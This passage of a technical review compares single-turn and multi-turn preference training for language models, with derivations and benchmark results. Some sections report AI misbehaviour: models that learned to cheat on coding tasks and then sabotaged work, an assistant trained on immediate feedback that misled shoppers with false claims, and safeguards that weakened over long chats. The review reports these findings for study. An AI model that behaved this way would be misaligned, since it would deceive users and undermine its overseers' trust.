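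Shani and colleagues make this objection to token-level DPO, noting that a multi-turn method has to handle human-written text that the model can't control. Rafailov and colleagues suggest extending DPO to branching conversations as future work. The luck term vanishes for a tool that always returns the same output for the same call, so their derivation could still apply to some agent tasks if raters compare complete trajectories.

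### When single-turn training is enough

The best defence of single-turn training is that a rater's choice may already take the future into account. Suppose raters judge a reply by its advantage under the best possible later play:

$$A^*(s, a) = Q^*(s, a) - V^*(s)$$

The best reply in any state has an advantage of 0, and every other reply has a negative advantage. In the Luigi's example, asking is the best option, so $V^* = 0.9$. Asking therefore has an advantage of 0, and booking immediately has an advantage of $0.5 - 0.9 = -0.4$. A model that always picks the reply with the highest advantage acts optimally over the whole conversation, even though it only compares replies at the current turn.

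Knox and colleagues prove that the discount factor makes no difference when advantage serves as the reward and the best available reward in every state is 0. No sequence of actions can then total more than 0, and picking the best reply each time achieves that total. Every state is therefore worth 0 under the best policy, so the term that single-turn training drops is zero anyway. They suggest that this could explain why the method has worked so well for chat, since developers would have been learning an advantage while calling it a reward.

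The labels alone are not enough to determine which of the two a reward model has learned. When each comparison covers a single reply, the training code and the fitted scores are the same under both interpretations. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) also notes that the standard method can be derived from either.

In *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022) tested how people choose between short clips of a game in which a van makes deliveries on a 10-by-10 grid. Reaching the destination earned 50 dollars, hitting a sheep cost 50, and each move cost a small amount. Participants learned the rules and played the game before comparing pairs of clips. After the researchers removed people who had misunderstood the task, 50 participants and 1,812 choices remained.

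One model of their choices used only the rewards within each clip. The other also included the change in the van's prospects from the clip's start to its end, which on this map is the same as using the advantage. Lower loss means better predictions.

| Model of human choices | Average loss |
|---|---|
| Coin flip | 0.69 |
| Rewards within the clip | 0.62 |
| Advantage | 0.57 |

Among pairs with the same difference in reward, people tended to prefer the clip that improved the van's prospects more. But neither model predicted individual choices well. The better one, with a loss of 0.57, gave the actual choice a typical probability of 57%, compared with 54% for the model based on rewards alone.

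The game also made it unusually easy to look ahead. The whole map was visible, the same move always had the same effect, and the participants knew what everything was worth. Knox and colleagues acknowledge that the advantage model assumes people can recognise the best behaviour, and that they are less likely to do so when they lack expertise. Someone rating a chatbot's question doesn't know whether the user will answer it, or, when rating a line of code, may not know which later step depends on it.

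Even a rater who thinks carefully about later turns might assume a different continuation from the one the model would produce. A clarifying question is worth 0.9 only if the model makes good use of the answer. If it used the answer correctly only half the time, asking would be worth 0.45, and guessing would be better. The labels in the clarifying-question experiment avoid this problem because they depend on the answers a trained model went on to give.

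Single-turn training is therefore enough when the task ends with the reply. It can also be enough for a longer task, but only if raters judge each reply by how the rest of the task will go with this model, and the conversation histories in the training data resemble those the model will produce. Short chats on familiar subjects probably come close to meeting these conditions. Long tasks with tools usually don't, because much depends on results that nobody has seen yet.

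Developers can't fix this by adding up the scores of single replies over a conversation. Adding a constant to every score makes no difference when training compares replies to the same prompt, but it matters when conversations vary in length. If every score were 1 point too high, a conversation with ten replies would earn 6 points more than an equally good one with four, and the policy would learn to prolong conversations. If every score were too low, it would learn to end them early. Knox and colleagues found the same effect in small grid worlds, where a policy that could earn a positive total by moving in a circle had no incentive to stop.

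## Does single-reply training carry over to long conversations and agent tasks?

Single-reply training carries over only in part. Current models do much worse on many tasks when a user reveals the details over several messages instead of all at once, although the best models lose little on programming. Models also rarely ask for missing information, and safety training on chat prompts can fail to carry over to agent tasks. Most of this evidence comes from testing one finished model in two settings, which can reveal a weakness but not its cause. The cause could be preference training, pretraining, training on example conversations or a general difficulty with long inputs. To isolate the effect of the training method, researchers have to train the same model in different ways or test it before and after training, and few have done so.

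### A task revealed piece by piece

In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) split 600 complete instructions from existing tests into pieces. For example, they split one school maths problem into five messages. The first was the question of how long Jay would need to get ready for a snowball fight, and later ones included the facts that he makes 20 snowballs an hour, wants 60 and loses 2 every 15 minutes to melting. GPT-4o-mini played the user and revealed at most one piece per turn. The researchers ran more than 200,000 conversations with 15 models on six kinds of task, including code, database queries and summaries.

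When the models got the instruction in pieces over a conversation, their performance was 39% lower on average than when they got the full instruction at the start. When the researchers listed the same pieces in a single message, the models kept 95.1% of their original performance, so the rewording explains little of the drop. The conversations also gave the models an advantage on tasks with right and wrong answers, because a conversation counted as a success if any attempt was correct.

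Most of the loss was in reliability. The researchers ran each conversation ten times. Scores in the best runs fell by 16% on average, while the gap between the best and worst runs more than doubled, to about 50 points. Models often guessed the missing details, gave a full answer too early and then built on it. Repeating every detail in a final message raised GPT-4o's average on four of the tasks from 59.1 to 76.6, still well below the 93.0 it scored with the full instruction. The model had all the information by then, so its own earlier replies probably lowered its score.

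Two models also translated a document about as well when it arrived two sentences at a time as when they got it all at once. The translation of one sentence usually stays correct when the next sentence arrives, whereas a new detail can change the entire solution to a maths problem.

This experiment isolates the effect of spreading information over several turns, but not the effect of training, because Laban and colleagues did not compare models trained in different ways.

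### Newer models

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test on newer models in *You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't*, using 414 tasks adapted from the same collection. Eight models averaged 91.7% accuracy when they received the full task in one message, but 55.4% when they received it in pieces. The table shows the change for three of them.

| Task | GPT-5.6 Luna | Claude Sonnet 5 | DeepSeek V4 Flash |
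|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 96% → 93% | 97% → 88% | 98% → 95% |
| Maths | 95% → 77% | 95% → 65% | 98% → 56% |
| Database queries | 94% → 43% | 94% → 42% | 93% → 36% |
| Tool calls | 87% → 41% | 95% → 51% | 94% → 38% |

The researchers suggest that recent progress in coding assistants may explain the good results on code. The large losses elsewhere may be partly due to scoring only the final reply. On database queries, GPT-5.6 Luna and the much smaller Qwen3 8B scored within five points of each other, which would be odd if the test measured only how well models follow a conversation.

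In another version, the user proposed a change and then rejected it. Average accuracy fell further, to 47.4%, and about 60% of the new errors contained the rejected change. But adding a rejected proposal to the single-message version also lowered accuracy by 7.5 points, so this confusion is not specific to long conversations.

Tack, Laban and Neville (2026), in *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent*, found smaller losses on some tasks when users gave details gradually. GPT 5.5's accuracy on school maths fell only from 99% to 96% when the user added details in two later messages. It fell to 80.5% when the user also changed details and switched between related tasks. On SWE-bench Verified, where models fix real software bugs, the full set of changes lowered GPT 5.5's score from 86% to 80%, a difference of only three bugs because the test had 50 problems. On a web research test, however, two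 late details alone lowered its accuracy from 65% to 46%.

Some models scored zero on the bug fixes when the user changed what they wanted during the conversation. GPT 5.1, which had scored 72% on the original versions, used up the 100 tool calls it was allowed per turn, mostly on searching through files. Restating the user's current request in full at every turn helped GPT 5.5. Its accuracy on database queries after a change of task rose from 65% to 75%, compared with 80% when the request came in a single message.

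*Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026) reports that models that look up documents before answering also do worse over several turns, though at least one kept nearly all of its single-turn performance. In *ThReadMed-QA* (2026), which used threads of real patients' questions, GPT-5's average score fell from 75.2 on the first question to 59.0 on follow-ups. Follow-up questions may be harder, so conversation length may not be the only cause. These four studies measured the drops by comparing settings, not training methods.

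### Holding on to an earlier answer

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Contextual Inertia*, blame errors in multi-turn conversations on the model's tendency to stick to its own earlier reasoning, which they call contextual inertia. They collected wrong final answers to problems that the models usually solved when given all the details in one message. GPT-4o sorted these errors by cause and attributed 70–90% of them to earlier replies. The final answer resembled the previous reply about equally closely whether the conversation ended well or badly, so the models seemed to rely on bad replies about as much as on good ones. GPT-4o's classification is only a judgement about causes, but it fits GPT-4o's own failure to recover fully when it was given every detail again.

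The researchers then used several single-turn methods to train small models on maths conversations. These methods optimised only the last reply to a fixed conversation history. The table shows accuracy for Qwen3 4B. In the first and last columns, the user adds details over several turns. In the middle column, the user starts with wrong details and then corrects them.

| Training | Maths, details added | Maths, details corrected | Code, details added |
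|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 77.2% | 81.4% | 37.0% |
| Imitation of correct answers | 82.6% | 80.9% | 44.4% |
| DPO | 78.4% | 80.1% | 41.6% |
| GRPO | 83.9% | 88.2% | 47.2% |
| GRPO with anchor | 90.3% | 89.8% | 55.2% |

GRPO earned a reward for correct answers. The last row adds a second reward, based on how likely the original model would have been to write the same reply if it had received all the details in one message, $x_{\text{full}}$:

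$$R_s = \left(\prod_{t=1}^{|y|} \pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid x_{\text{full}},\, y_{<t})\right)^{1/|y|}$$

The reward is the geometric mean of the probabilities of the reply's tokens. For a two-token reply with probabilities 0.9 and 0.4, the reward is $\sqrt{0.9 \times 0.4} = 0.6$. A reply that relies on an outdated detail tends to score low, because the original model would be unlikely to generate it when given the correct details. The reward thus uses the model's skill with single messages to guide its replies in conversations.

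This experiment does compare training methods, and it suggests that scoring one reply at a time is only part of the problem. None of the methods credited a reply for its effect on later turns, yet GRPO produced clear gains when the training histories contained the model's own misleading replies. Models trained only on maths also improved at code. Much of the weakness may therefore come from the mismatch between the histories in training data and those that occur in use.

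This conclusion has two limits. The rewards came from correct answers and the original model's probabilities, not from human choices. The training also teaches a model to recover from a bad history but not to prevent one, for example by asking a question before it answers.

### Asking for missing information

In *Don't Guess, Ask Wisely*, Zhang, Bao and colleagues (2026) tested whether models ask such questions. Their benchmark, VagueBench, starts from 250 complete requests based on real messages to a commercial assistant. They made two vaguer versions of each, one that hides the user's goal and another that also removes details. For instance, a request to summarise an article in five bullet points about its economic implications becomes "Help me work on this article".

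Seven models each asked a question before answering fewer than 11% of the vague requests. GPT-5.4 did so for 1.6% of requests with an unclear goal and 10.8% of those that also lacked details. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the rates were 8.8% and 8.4%, respectively. Larger models did not consistently ask more often than smaller ones.

Zhang and colleagues suggest that single-reply training that rewards direct answers discourages models from asking questions. That is plausible, but they did not test models before and after such training. In their tests, an instruction that encouraged questions raised how often Qwen3.5 27B asked them from about 2% to 38% on requests with an unclear goal and 47% on the vaguest ones. But the prompted model also asked questions on 43% of the complete requests, so the instruction made it ask more often without making it much better at judging when to ask.

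Further training improved that judgement. After learning to imitate good conversations, the model asked questions on 82–86% of vague requests and only 6.4% of complete ones. A form of reinforcement learning that also credits a question for its later effects raised the rate on vague requests to 88–91% and lowered the rate on complete ones to 5.2%. Imitation therefore achieved most of the gain, though the researchers had selected the examples by how well the conversations turned out. The simulated user always answered relevant questions, which real users might not do.

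### Safeguards in long conversations

OpenAI reported a similar problem with safety in *Helping people when they need it most* (August 2025). The company wrote that ChatGPT's safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges and that parts of the model's safety training may degrade as a conversation grows. For example, ChatGPT might correctly point to a suicide hotline when a user first mentions suicidal intent, but give an answer that goes against its safeguards after many messages. The post describes problems with a product, not a controlled experiment, so it doesn't identify which part of the training was at fault.

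OpenAI then began sending some sensitive conversations to its reasoning models and introduced parental controls. In October 2025, it reported that in its own tests, an updated GPT-5 stayed more than 95% reliable in long, difficult conversations. The update shows that developers can reduce the problem, but OpenAI did not publish a comparison showing which change helped.

### Agents that use tools

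An agent's choice of tool can determine whether later steps are possible. In *Choosing Before Acting*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe an agent that has to complete an online course quiz. It must start an attempt before it can see the questions, but a model trained on successful examples tried to list the questions first, and its later steps failed.

In a pilot study, researchers examined points where an agent could choose between tools, and compared the model's ranking of the tools with how often each choice led to success. At 49% of these points, the tool the model ranked higher did worse than an alternative. If each comparison involved two tools with different success rates, the model's ranking was barely better than chance. Mistakes were also hard to undo. Of the failed attempts, 95% could not be rescued by going back one step, and 76% could not be rescued by going back four.

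These figures show a weakness in choosing tools, but they are weak evidence about preference training. The rankings came from the model itself, not from a reward model trained on human choices. The paper also doesn't report which model the pilot used or how many decisions it covered.

Li and colleagues trained a separate network to estimate how likely each tool call was to lead to success. They used the estimates both to choose calls and to reward the agent in training. Across three benchmarks and two small models, the agents succeeded on 49.7% of tasks on average, compared with 43.7% when the estimates were not used to choose calls during training runs. GPT-4o judged success, and partial completion counted, so the absolute rates are generous. The comparison supports looking ahead when choosing tools, but it did not include an agent trained on human preferences.

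*Natural Emergent Misalignment* (MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) comes closer to isolating a cause. It studies models that had learned to cheat on coding tasks and, as a result, misbehaved more widely, including by sabotaging work. After RLHF safety training with ordinary chat prompts, the models behaved well on chat-like tests but still misbehaved on agent tasks. More varied safety training was effective against this misbehaviour.

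Because both kinds of safety training used RLHF, the result suggests that the range of situations in the training data was a cause. It doesn't show that scoring single replies was the problem. The researchers had also deliberately made cheating likely, so the experiment doesn't measure how common such a gap is in ordinary models.

### What carries over

The effects of preference training often extend well beyond the examples in its data. InstructGPT's training data was overwhelmingly English and contained little code, but Ouyang and colleagues found that the model could often follow instructions in other languages and answer questions about code. It sometimes replied in English to instructions in another language. These were informal observations, so they don't separate the effect of preference training from that of the earlier training on demonstrations.

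In *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023) found that RLHF generalised better to new inputs than imitation alone, especially when those inputs differed more from the training data. In *Preference Tuning for Toxicity Mitigation Generalizes Across Languages*, Li, Yong and Bach (2024) trained models with DPO using only English data. In one 1.3-billion-parameter model, the probability of a toxic continuation fell from 46.8% to 3.9% across 17 languages. Both studies isolate the effect of training much better than the conversation tests do. But they tested new inputs and languages in single replies, so they don't show that the training carries over to a long series of decisions.

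Refusals can also extend to tool use, though unevenly. In *AgentHarm*, Andriushchenko, Souly and colleagues (2024) gave agents openly harmful tasks. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused most of them, while several other leading models carried out many, even though no one had tried to trick them. Claude's developers may also have trained it on agent tasks, so the test can't show how many of its refusals were due to chat training.

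## How do multi-turn methods change the training?

Multi-turn methods give a reply credit for what happens after it. Some learn from comparisons of complete conversations. Others simulate the rest of a conversation before scoring a reply, adapt DPO to a series of replies, or estimate how much each reply contributed to the final result. In published experiments, policies trained this way usually beat policies trained on single replies. The smallest margins are two or three percentage points, and in the most lopsided result the multi-turn policy wins 95% of comparisons. Language models played the users and supplied the labels in most of these experiments, so the results are better evidence about the training methods than about what real users would prefer.

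### Comparing whole conversations

Shani and colleagues extended Nash learning from single replies to conversations. In their method, multi-turn preference optimisation (MTPO), the policy generates two conversations from the same prompt. A preference model then compares them, so nobody has to label individual replies.

Training still has to work out how good a reply in the middle of a conversation is. There is no reward to add up, so MTPO uses the chance of beating a rival policy $\pi'$. Leaving out the KL penalties, the value of giving reply $y$ after the conversation so far, $x$, is

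$$Q^{\pi,\pi'}(x, y) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\big[\mathcal{P}(x_{\text{end}} \succ \pi') \mid x, y\big]$$

where $x_{\text{end}}$ is the finished conversation. The policy continues from $x$, but the rival starts again from the first prompt. A reply therefore has a high value only if it leads to a conversation that beats those with a different opening, as well as those that began the same way.

During training, the rival is the current policy $\pi_t$ itself. Each update sets

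$$\pi_{t+1}(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)^{\alpha\eta}\; \pi_t(y \mid x)^{1-\alpha\eta}\; e^{\eta\, Q(x,y)}$$

The last factor favours replies that tend to lead to winning conversations, and the first pulls the policy back towards the reference policy. The step size is $\eta$, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the pull.

In the Luigi's example, asking which branch the user meant led to a correct booking 90% of the time, compared with 50% for booking immediately. Suppose the current and reference policies both ask half the time, so the rival succeeds in 70% of conversations. The judge prefers the conversation with a correct booking and flips a coin if both or neither are correct. A conversation that opens with the question then wins 60% of comparisons against the rival, and one that opens with a booking wins 40%. With $\alpha = 0.1$ and $\eta = 1$, one update multiplies the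 odds of asking by $e^{0.2} \approx 1.22$, so the policy asks 55% of the time. After ten updates it asks 79% of the time, and it eventually settles at 88%.

Shani and colleagues proved that MTPO converges to the only Nash equilibrium of this game, with KL penalties included. For conversations of $H$ turns, values no larger than $Q_{\max}$ and a suitably shrinking step size, the distance after $t$ updates satisfies

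$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi^* \,\|\, \pi_t) \le \frac{32\, H\, Q_{\max}^2}{\alpha^2 (t+1)}$$

Doubling the number of updates roughly halves the bound. But for ten turns, $\alpha = 0.1$ and values no larger than 1, the bound falls below 1 only after about 32,000 updates. The proof also assumes the algorithm can set probabilities separately for every possible conversation history. The version for neural networks drops the term that keeps each update close to the previous policy, so the theorem supports the design without guaranteeing its results in practice.

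The researchers also derived a multi-turn form of RLHF, which replaces the chance of winning with a Bradley–Terry reward for the finished conversation. MTPO-τ, a variant of MTPO, generates its conversations from a blend of the current and reference policies. All three methods use a value network that outputs one number per turn instead of per token.

### A teaching dialogue and a car sale

To test these algorithms, Shani and colleagues trained a policy to play a teacher explaining a topic to a student. Gemini Ultra wrote example dialogues in which, for instance, the student learns best through discussion and the teacher likes to lecture. The researchers used these dialogues to train one T5 model as the teacher and another as the student. Gemini Ultra then compared pairs of conversations for clear explanations, active participation and a student who felt comfortable asking questions.

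The single-turn baseline was trained on choices between two replies at the same point in a conversation. The judge was told to consider how each reply would affect the whole conversation. The table shows how often Gemini Ultra chose the first method's conversations over the second's.

| Comparison | 770 million parameters | 3 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Multi-turn RLHF against single-turn RLHF | 54.8% | 82.0% |
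| MTPO-τ against single-turn RLHF | 72.3% | 95.1% |
| MTPO-τ against multi-turn RLHF | 71.2% | 86.1% |

The advantage of multi-turn RLHF was slight with the smaller model and large with the bigger one. Gemini Ultra, rather than people, supplied the training labels and judged the results, so the experiment measures how well each method learns Gemini Ultra's teaching preferences, which might differ from those of real students.

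For a second single-turn baseline, the researchers labelled candidate replies by continuing the conversation from each one to its end and comparing the endings. With a smaller model, Flan-T5 XL, as judge, this baseline won only 48.5% of comparisons with the ordinary single-turn baseline, and multi-turn RLHF beat it 59.2% of the time. Shani and colleagues suggest that such labels become inaccurate as training changes how the model continues conversations.

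In the other experiment, the policy played a car dealer trying to get the highest price from a simulated customer. Ordinary reinforcement learning on the sale price reached an average reward of 58.4. MTPO, given only preferences computed from the prices, reached 57.1. When the algorithms first had to learn a model of the preferences from a fixed dataset, MTPO reached 58.6 and multi-turn RLHF reached 53.2. With MTPO, comparisons of whole conversations thus trained the dealer about as well as the prices themselves did. This experiment had no single-turn baseline, so it doesn't measure the benefit of multi-turn training.

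### Scoring a reply by its simulated future

A judgement of a whole conversation doesn't show which reply made it better or worse. Some methods therefore still compare candidate replies at a single point, but simulate how the conversation would continue after each one.

The clarifying-question experiment by Zhang and colleagues is the simplest case, with only one simulated exchange. If a direct answer satisfies as many users as a question does, the direct answer is preferred, which discourages needless questions. The researchers trained with one user simulator and tested with another, GPT-4, so that the policy couldn't succeed just by adapting to the first simulator.

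How the researchers scored the outcome mattered as much as looking ahead. Llama 2 reached an F1 score of 32.8 when they ranked questions by whether the final answers were correct. When they ranked questions by the probability the model gave to the correct answers, it scored 27.2, slightly below its 28.3 with the single-turn reward model. They also used a separate model to answer after the user's clarification, and merging the two models lowered the best score to 28.7.

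Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, look further ahead and cover writing, programming and maths. To score a reply $m$, they have GPT-4o-mini play a user with a goal $g$ and continue the conversation with the model for up to $w$ turns. The reply's reward is the average score of the resulting conversations:

$$\mathrm{MR}(m) = \mathbb{E}_{\text{future}}\big[R^*(\text{history},\, m,\, \text{future} \mid g)\big]$$

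The score $R^*$ is the sum of three parts: how well the final result matches a reference solution, a language model's rating of the conversation on qualities such as engagement, and a penalty of up to 1 for the amount of text.

In one example, a user wants a function that splits a text file into words. One candidate reply provides code immediately but assumes the user wants lowercase text with common words removed. Another asks about the user's preferences. A judge of immediate helpfulness favoured the code. Both replies scored zero on immediate correctness, because the code was wrong and the clarifying question contained no code. When the simulation ran two or three turns ahead, the question scored much higher.

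Wu and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B with these rewards and tested it with simulated users.

| Model | Documents (similarity to target text) | Code that passed tests | Maths problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 32.2 | 9.3% | 11.0% |
| Original, prompted to ask questions | 35.0 | 11.0% | 12.5% |
| CollabLLM with PPO | 38.5 | 14.0% | 13.0% |
| CollabLLM with online DPO | 36.8 | 13.0% | 16.5% |

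The paper reports that online DPO achieved an average relative improvement of 18.5% over the best baselines. The absolute gains are about 2 to 4 points. Neither baseline had any further training, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of looking ahead. In a separate comparison on the document task, which does isolate that effect, rewards that included one to three simulated future turns worked better than rewards for the immediate reply alone. This was true even when the immediate reward had the same kinds of components. Including two future turns gave a good balance between performance and computation.

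Wu and colleagues also recruited 201 people to write a document with one of the models. Of those who used CollabLLM, 56.9% rated the finished document as very good, compared with 39.3% of those who used the original model. CollabLLM users spent 10.4% less time than people using the original model and 15.6% less than people using the prompted model. This is some of the best evidence that training with simulated users can help real users, although some participants complained that the model asked for information they had already given.

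The model also learned to ask for clarification too often. On a separate test of questions about a text, it answered 72% of clear questions directly, down from 90% for the original model. It did improve on ambiguous questions, asking for clarification on 53% of them, up from 16%.

### Feedback after the outcome

Even the end of a conversation can be too early to judge it. Suppose a shopping assistant falsely says that a television has 8K resolution. The customer may rate the chat highly, buy the television and only discover at home that the claim was false. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) addresses this by showing evaluators a simulated outcome before they give feedback.

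Let $U(s)$ be how well things can be expected to turn out for the user if the true situation is $s$. Liang and colleagues distinguish two values:

$$V_{\text{foresight}} = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim b}\big[U(s)\big], \qquad V_{\text{hindsight}} = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim W}\big[U(s)\big]$$

Here $b$ is what the user believes after the conversation, and $W$ is the assumed state of the world in a simulation. The assistant can change $b$ with false claims, so training on immediate feedback can reward it for making the user too optimistic. If $W$ is set without using the assistant's claims about the products, those claims affect the outcome only through what the user decides to do, and a lie that leads to a bad purchase lowers the score.

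In the experiments, Llama 3.1 70B played a customer who talked to the assistant and chose one of three products or none, then acted as the evaluator and compared two such interactions. For hindsight feedback, the evaluator first received information on whether the chosen product met the customer's requirement. The researchers measured true utility separately, scoring no purchase as 0, an unsuitable product as −1, and a suitable one as up to 1, depending on the price. When they trained Llama 2 7B with PPO, hindsight feedback raised both simulated satisfaction and true utility, whereas with immediate feedback satisfaction rose but true utility fell below zero.

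They then trained two versions of Llama 3 8B with DPO, one on each kind of feedback, and tested them with 200 people in ten shopping scenarios.

| | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on hindsight feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Rating at the end of the chat (1–5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome (1–5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

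Participants rated the two assistants almost equally at the end of the chat, so ordinary feedback would not have revealed which one was misleading them. The purchases were simulated, and participants chose from a short menu of questions with prepared answers. It is also much easier to simulate whether a television has a particular feature than to simulate the consequences of career advice. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that longer chains of consequences need more elaborate methods.

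### Why DPO's terms stop cancelling

DPO's $\beta \log Z$ terms cancel only between replies to the same prompt, and two conversations usually share only their first. If we apply DPO's formula to each reply in a pair of two-turn conversations and add up the results, the comparison still contains

$$\beta \log Z(s_2^w) - \beta \log Z(s_2^l)$$

where $s_2^w$ and $s_2^l$ are the histories before the second reply in the preferred and rejected conversations. $Z$ is larger when the reference policy is likely to give a high-scoring reply. If one user has named a branch of Luigi's and the other has left, the two terms will be very different.

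Xiong, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *Building Math Agents with Multi-Turn Iterative Preference Learning*, work backwards from the final reply. At each turn, $\beta \log Z(s)$ equals the value of the situation $s$ under the best policy. The previous reply's value is the average of this quantity over the possible responses to it, so most of the terms cancel. The luck term from the earlier derivation remains, which is how much better or worse the responses were than expected.

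In maths problems with a code interpreter, luck is usually zero because the same code gives the same output. Xiong and colleagues can therefore use a simple loss. With $h_\theta(y_k)$ as the log-ratio of the $k$-th reply to the reference policy, it is

$$-\log \sigma\Big(\beta \sum_k h_\theta(y_k^w) - \beta \sum_k h_\theta(y_k^l)\Big)$$

The sums include only text that the model wrote. The training software masks the interpreter's output, since the model shouldn't be rewarded or penalized for it.

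The model solves problems with the interpreter, and a program checks the final answers to determine which attempts count as preferred. The updated model then makes new attempts for the next round. Gemma 1.1 7B improved from 77.5% to 83.9% on the school problems of GSM8K and from 46.1% to 51.2% on the harder MATH test. The newer Gemma 2 9B gained 2.2 and 3.5 points. These gains are over a model trained on worked examples, so they include the effect of further training as well as the new loss. Results were also better when the researchers replaced the reference policy with the latest policy after each round, which lets the model move further from its starting point.

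Xiong and colleagues say that the loss is biased for conversations with people, because luck is no longer zero. They suggest estimating the luck with a value network and correcting for it, but leave this to future work. The correction would remove much of DPO's simplicity.

### DMPO: one constant for the whole task

Shi, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Direct Multi-Turn Preference Optimization for Language Agents*, remove the dependence on the situation by changing the KL penalty. Their method, DMPO, penalises changes in how often the policy reaches each situation $s$ and takes each action $a$ there, written $d(s,a)$. The best solution is then

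$$d^*(s,a) = \frac{1}{Z}\, d_{\text{ref}}(s,a)\, e^{r(s,a)/\beta}$$

with a single $Z$ for the whole task. This still doesn't cancel if the trajectories differ in length. Without discounting, a trajectory of eight replies contributes $\beta \log Z$ eight times and one of three replies contributes it three times. DMPO therefore divides each trajectory's total by its discounted length. The probabilities of the environment's responses cancel, since they are the same for both policies.

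The resulting loss looks like Xiong and colleagues' version, but gives the reply at step $t$ of a trajectory with $T$ replies the weight

$$\phi(t, T) = \frac{\gamma^t - \gamma^T}{1 - \gamma^T}$$

For five replies and $\gamma = 0.9$, the weights are 1, 0.76, 0.54, 0.34 and 0.16. Early replies count most, which also reduces the influence of meaningless text late in failed attempts.

Shi and colleagues call their loss an approximation, because a policy can't always achieve the ideal $d^*$ when each situation contains the full history. *SDPO* (2025) also objects that DMPO's derivation applies the discount factor twice. It instead compares segments selected from the two conversations, which allows control over the segments' lengths.

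DMPO's measured gains were small. Shi and colleagues compared it with DPO on simulated shopping, science experiments and household tasks, using expert trajectories as the preferred examples and the model's own attempts as the rejected ones. With noisy rejected examples, DMPO scored higher in eight of ten comparisons, by 0.005 to 0.025 on a scale from 0 to 1, and its largest loss was 0.041. With cleaner examples, they also compared it with a method that repeatedly collects new attempts and trains on them with DPO. DMPO scored 0.039 higher on familiar science tasks, but less than 0.01 higher on unfamiliar science tasks and on shopping.

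### REFUEL: two futures from the same point

Gao and colleagues make the terms cancel by choosing the data differently. In their method, REFUEL, the current policy talks to a simulated user until the conversation ends. The software then returns to a randomly chosen turn, has the policy write another reply there, and continues to a second ending. Both replies follow the same history $s$, so $Z(s)$ cancels. A reward model scores the two complete conversations, and training minimises

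$$\left(\frac{1}{\eta}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y \mid s)}{\pi_t(y \mid s)} - \log\frac{\pi(y' \mid s)}{\pi_t(y' \mid s)}\right] - \big[r - r'\big]\right)^2$$

where $\pi_t$ is the policy at the start of the round, and $r$ and $r'$ are the two scores.

The simulated user's responses still add random variation to the scores, but this variation averages out because squared error is smallest when the prediction equals the average. If a correct booking in the Luigi's example scores 1 and any other ending scores 0, a conversation that opens with the question scores 1 more than one that opens with a booking in 45% of pairs, the same in 50% and 1 less in 5%. The average difference is 0.4. With $\eta = 5$, a policy that asked half the time would learn to ask 88% of the time.

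The researchers trained Llama 3 8B in conversations of up to five turns, with Llama 3.1 70B as the user. Their baselines included REBEL, which uses the same form of update. This makes it possible to separate the effect of looking ahead from that of training on the policy's own conversation histories. The table shows how often GPT-4 preferred each trained model to the original, averaged over five turns.

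| | Histories from the dataset | Histories from the current policy |
|---|---|---|
| Only the last reply trained | 51.5% | 54.2% |
| Replies at any turn trained on the final score | 54.2% | 56.6% |

Each change added between two and three points. The bottom-right figure is for REFUEL after two rounds, up from 56.3% after one. REFUEL also beat the much larger Llama 3.1 70B on the fourth and fifth turns, but the larger model had a higher average over all five, at 61.2%.

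In a second test, the user's questions came from existing conversations and didn't change in response to the model's replies. On one of the two datasets, REFUEL won 79.6% of comparisons, and training only the last reply on the model's own histories won 73.4%. Training replies at every turn on histories from the dataset won 34.4%. Looking ahead doesn't reliably help if the training histories are unlike those the model will produce.

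### Giving each reply its own credit

When the only reward comes at the end of a task, GRPO reinforces every reply in a successful attempt equally, whether or not it was useful. PPO can give replies different amounts of credit, but the common version estimates a value after every token. The text grows by one token at a time within a reply, but it can grow by an entire web page between replies. In *Turn-PPO*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025) argue that mixing such small and large changes makes the value network less accurate.

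Turn-PPO treats a whole reply as one action. The value network makes one prediction per turn, after the latest message from the user or tool. If the only reward is $R$ at the end of $N$ turns, the one-step advantages are

$$A_n = \gamma V_{n+1} - V_n \quad (n < N), \qquad A_N = R - V_N$$

and the algorithm blends them over several turns in the same way as ordinary PPO.

In the Luigi's example, suppose the policy asks half the time, so the value before its first reply is 0.7. If it asks and the user names a branch, the value rises to 1. With no discounting, the question gets an advantage of 0.3, and the correct booking that follows gets 0 because the value network's estimate was already 1. If the user leaves, the question gets −0.7. Over many conversations, asking has an average advantage of $0.9 \times 0.3 - 0.1 \times 0.7 = 0.2$, and booking immediately has an average advantage of −0.2.

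Working with turns also makes discounting practical. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward ten turns away keeps 90% of its weight, but a reward 2,000 tokens away keeps about two billionths. Li and colleagues therefore had to leave $\gamma$ at 1 for the token-level version, while 0.99 worked well for Turn-PPO. Clipping applies to whole replies, so the update can skip an entire reply if its probability has changed too much.

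The methods were tested on WebShop, a simulated online shop, and Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle in which a bad move can be irreversible. The figures are average rewards, which are on different scales for the two tasks.

| Task and model | GRPO | Token-level PPO | Turn-PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop, Qwen2.5 3B | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.75 |
| WebShop, Qwen3 1.7B without long reasoning | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.80 |
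| WebShop, Qwen3 1.7B with long reasoning | Crashed | 0.54 | 0.55 |
| Sokoban, Qwen2.5 3B | Crashed | 1.93 | 2.29 |
| Sokoban, Qwen2.5 7B | Crashed | 2.90 | 3.74 |

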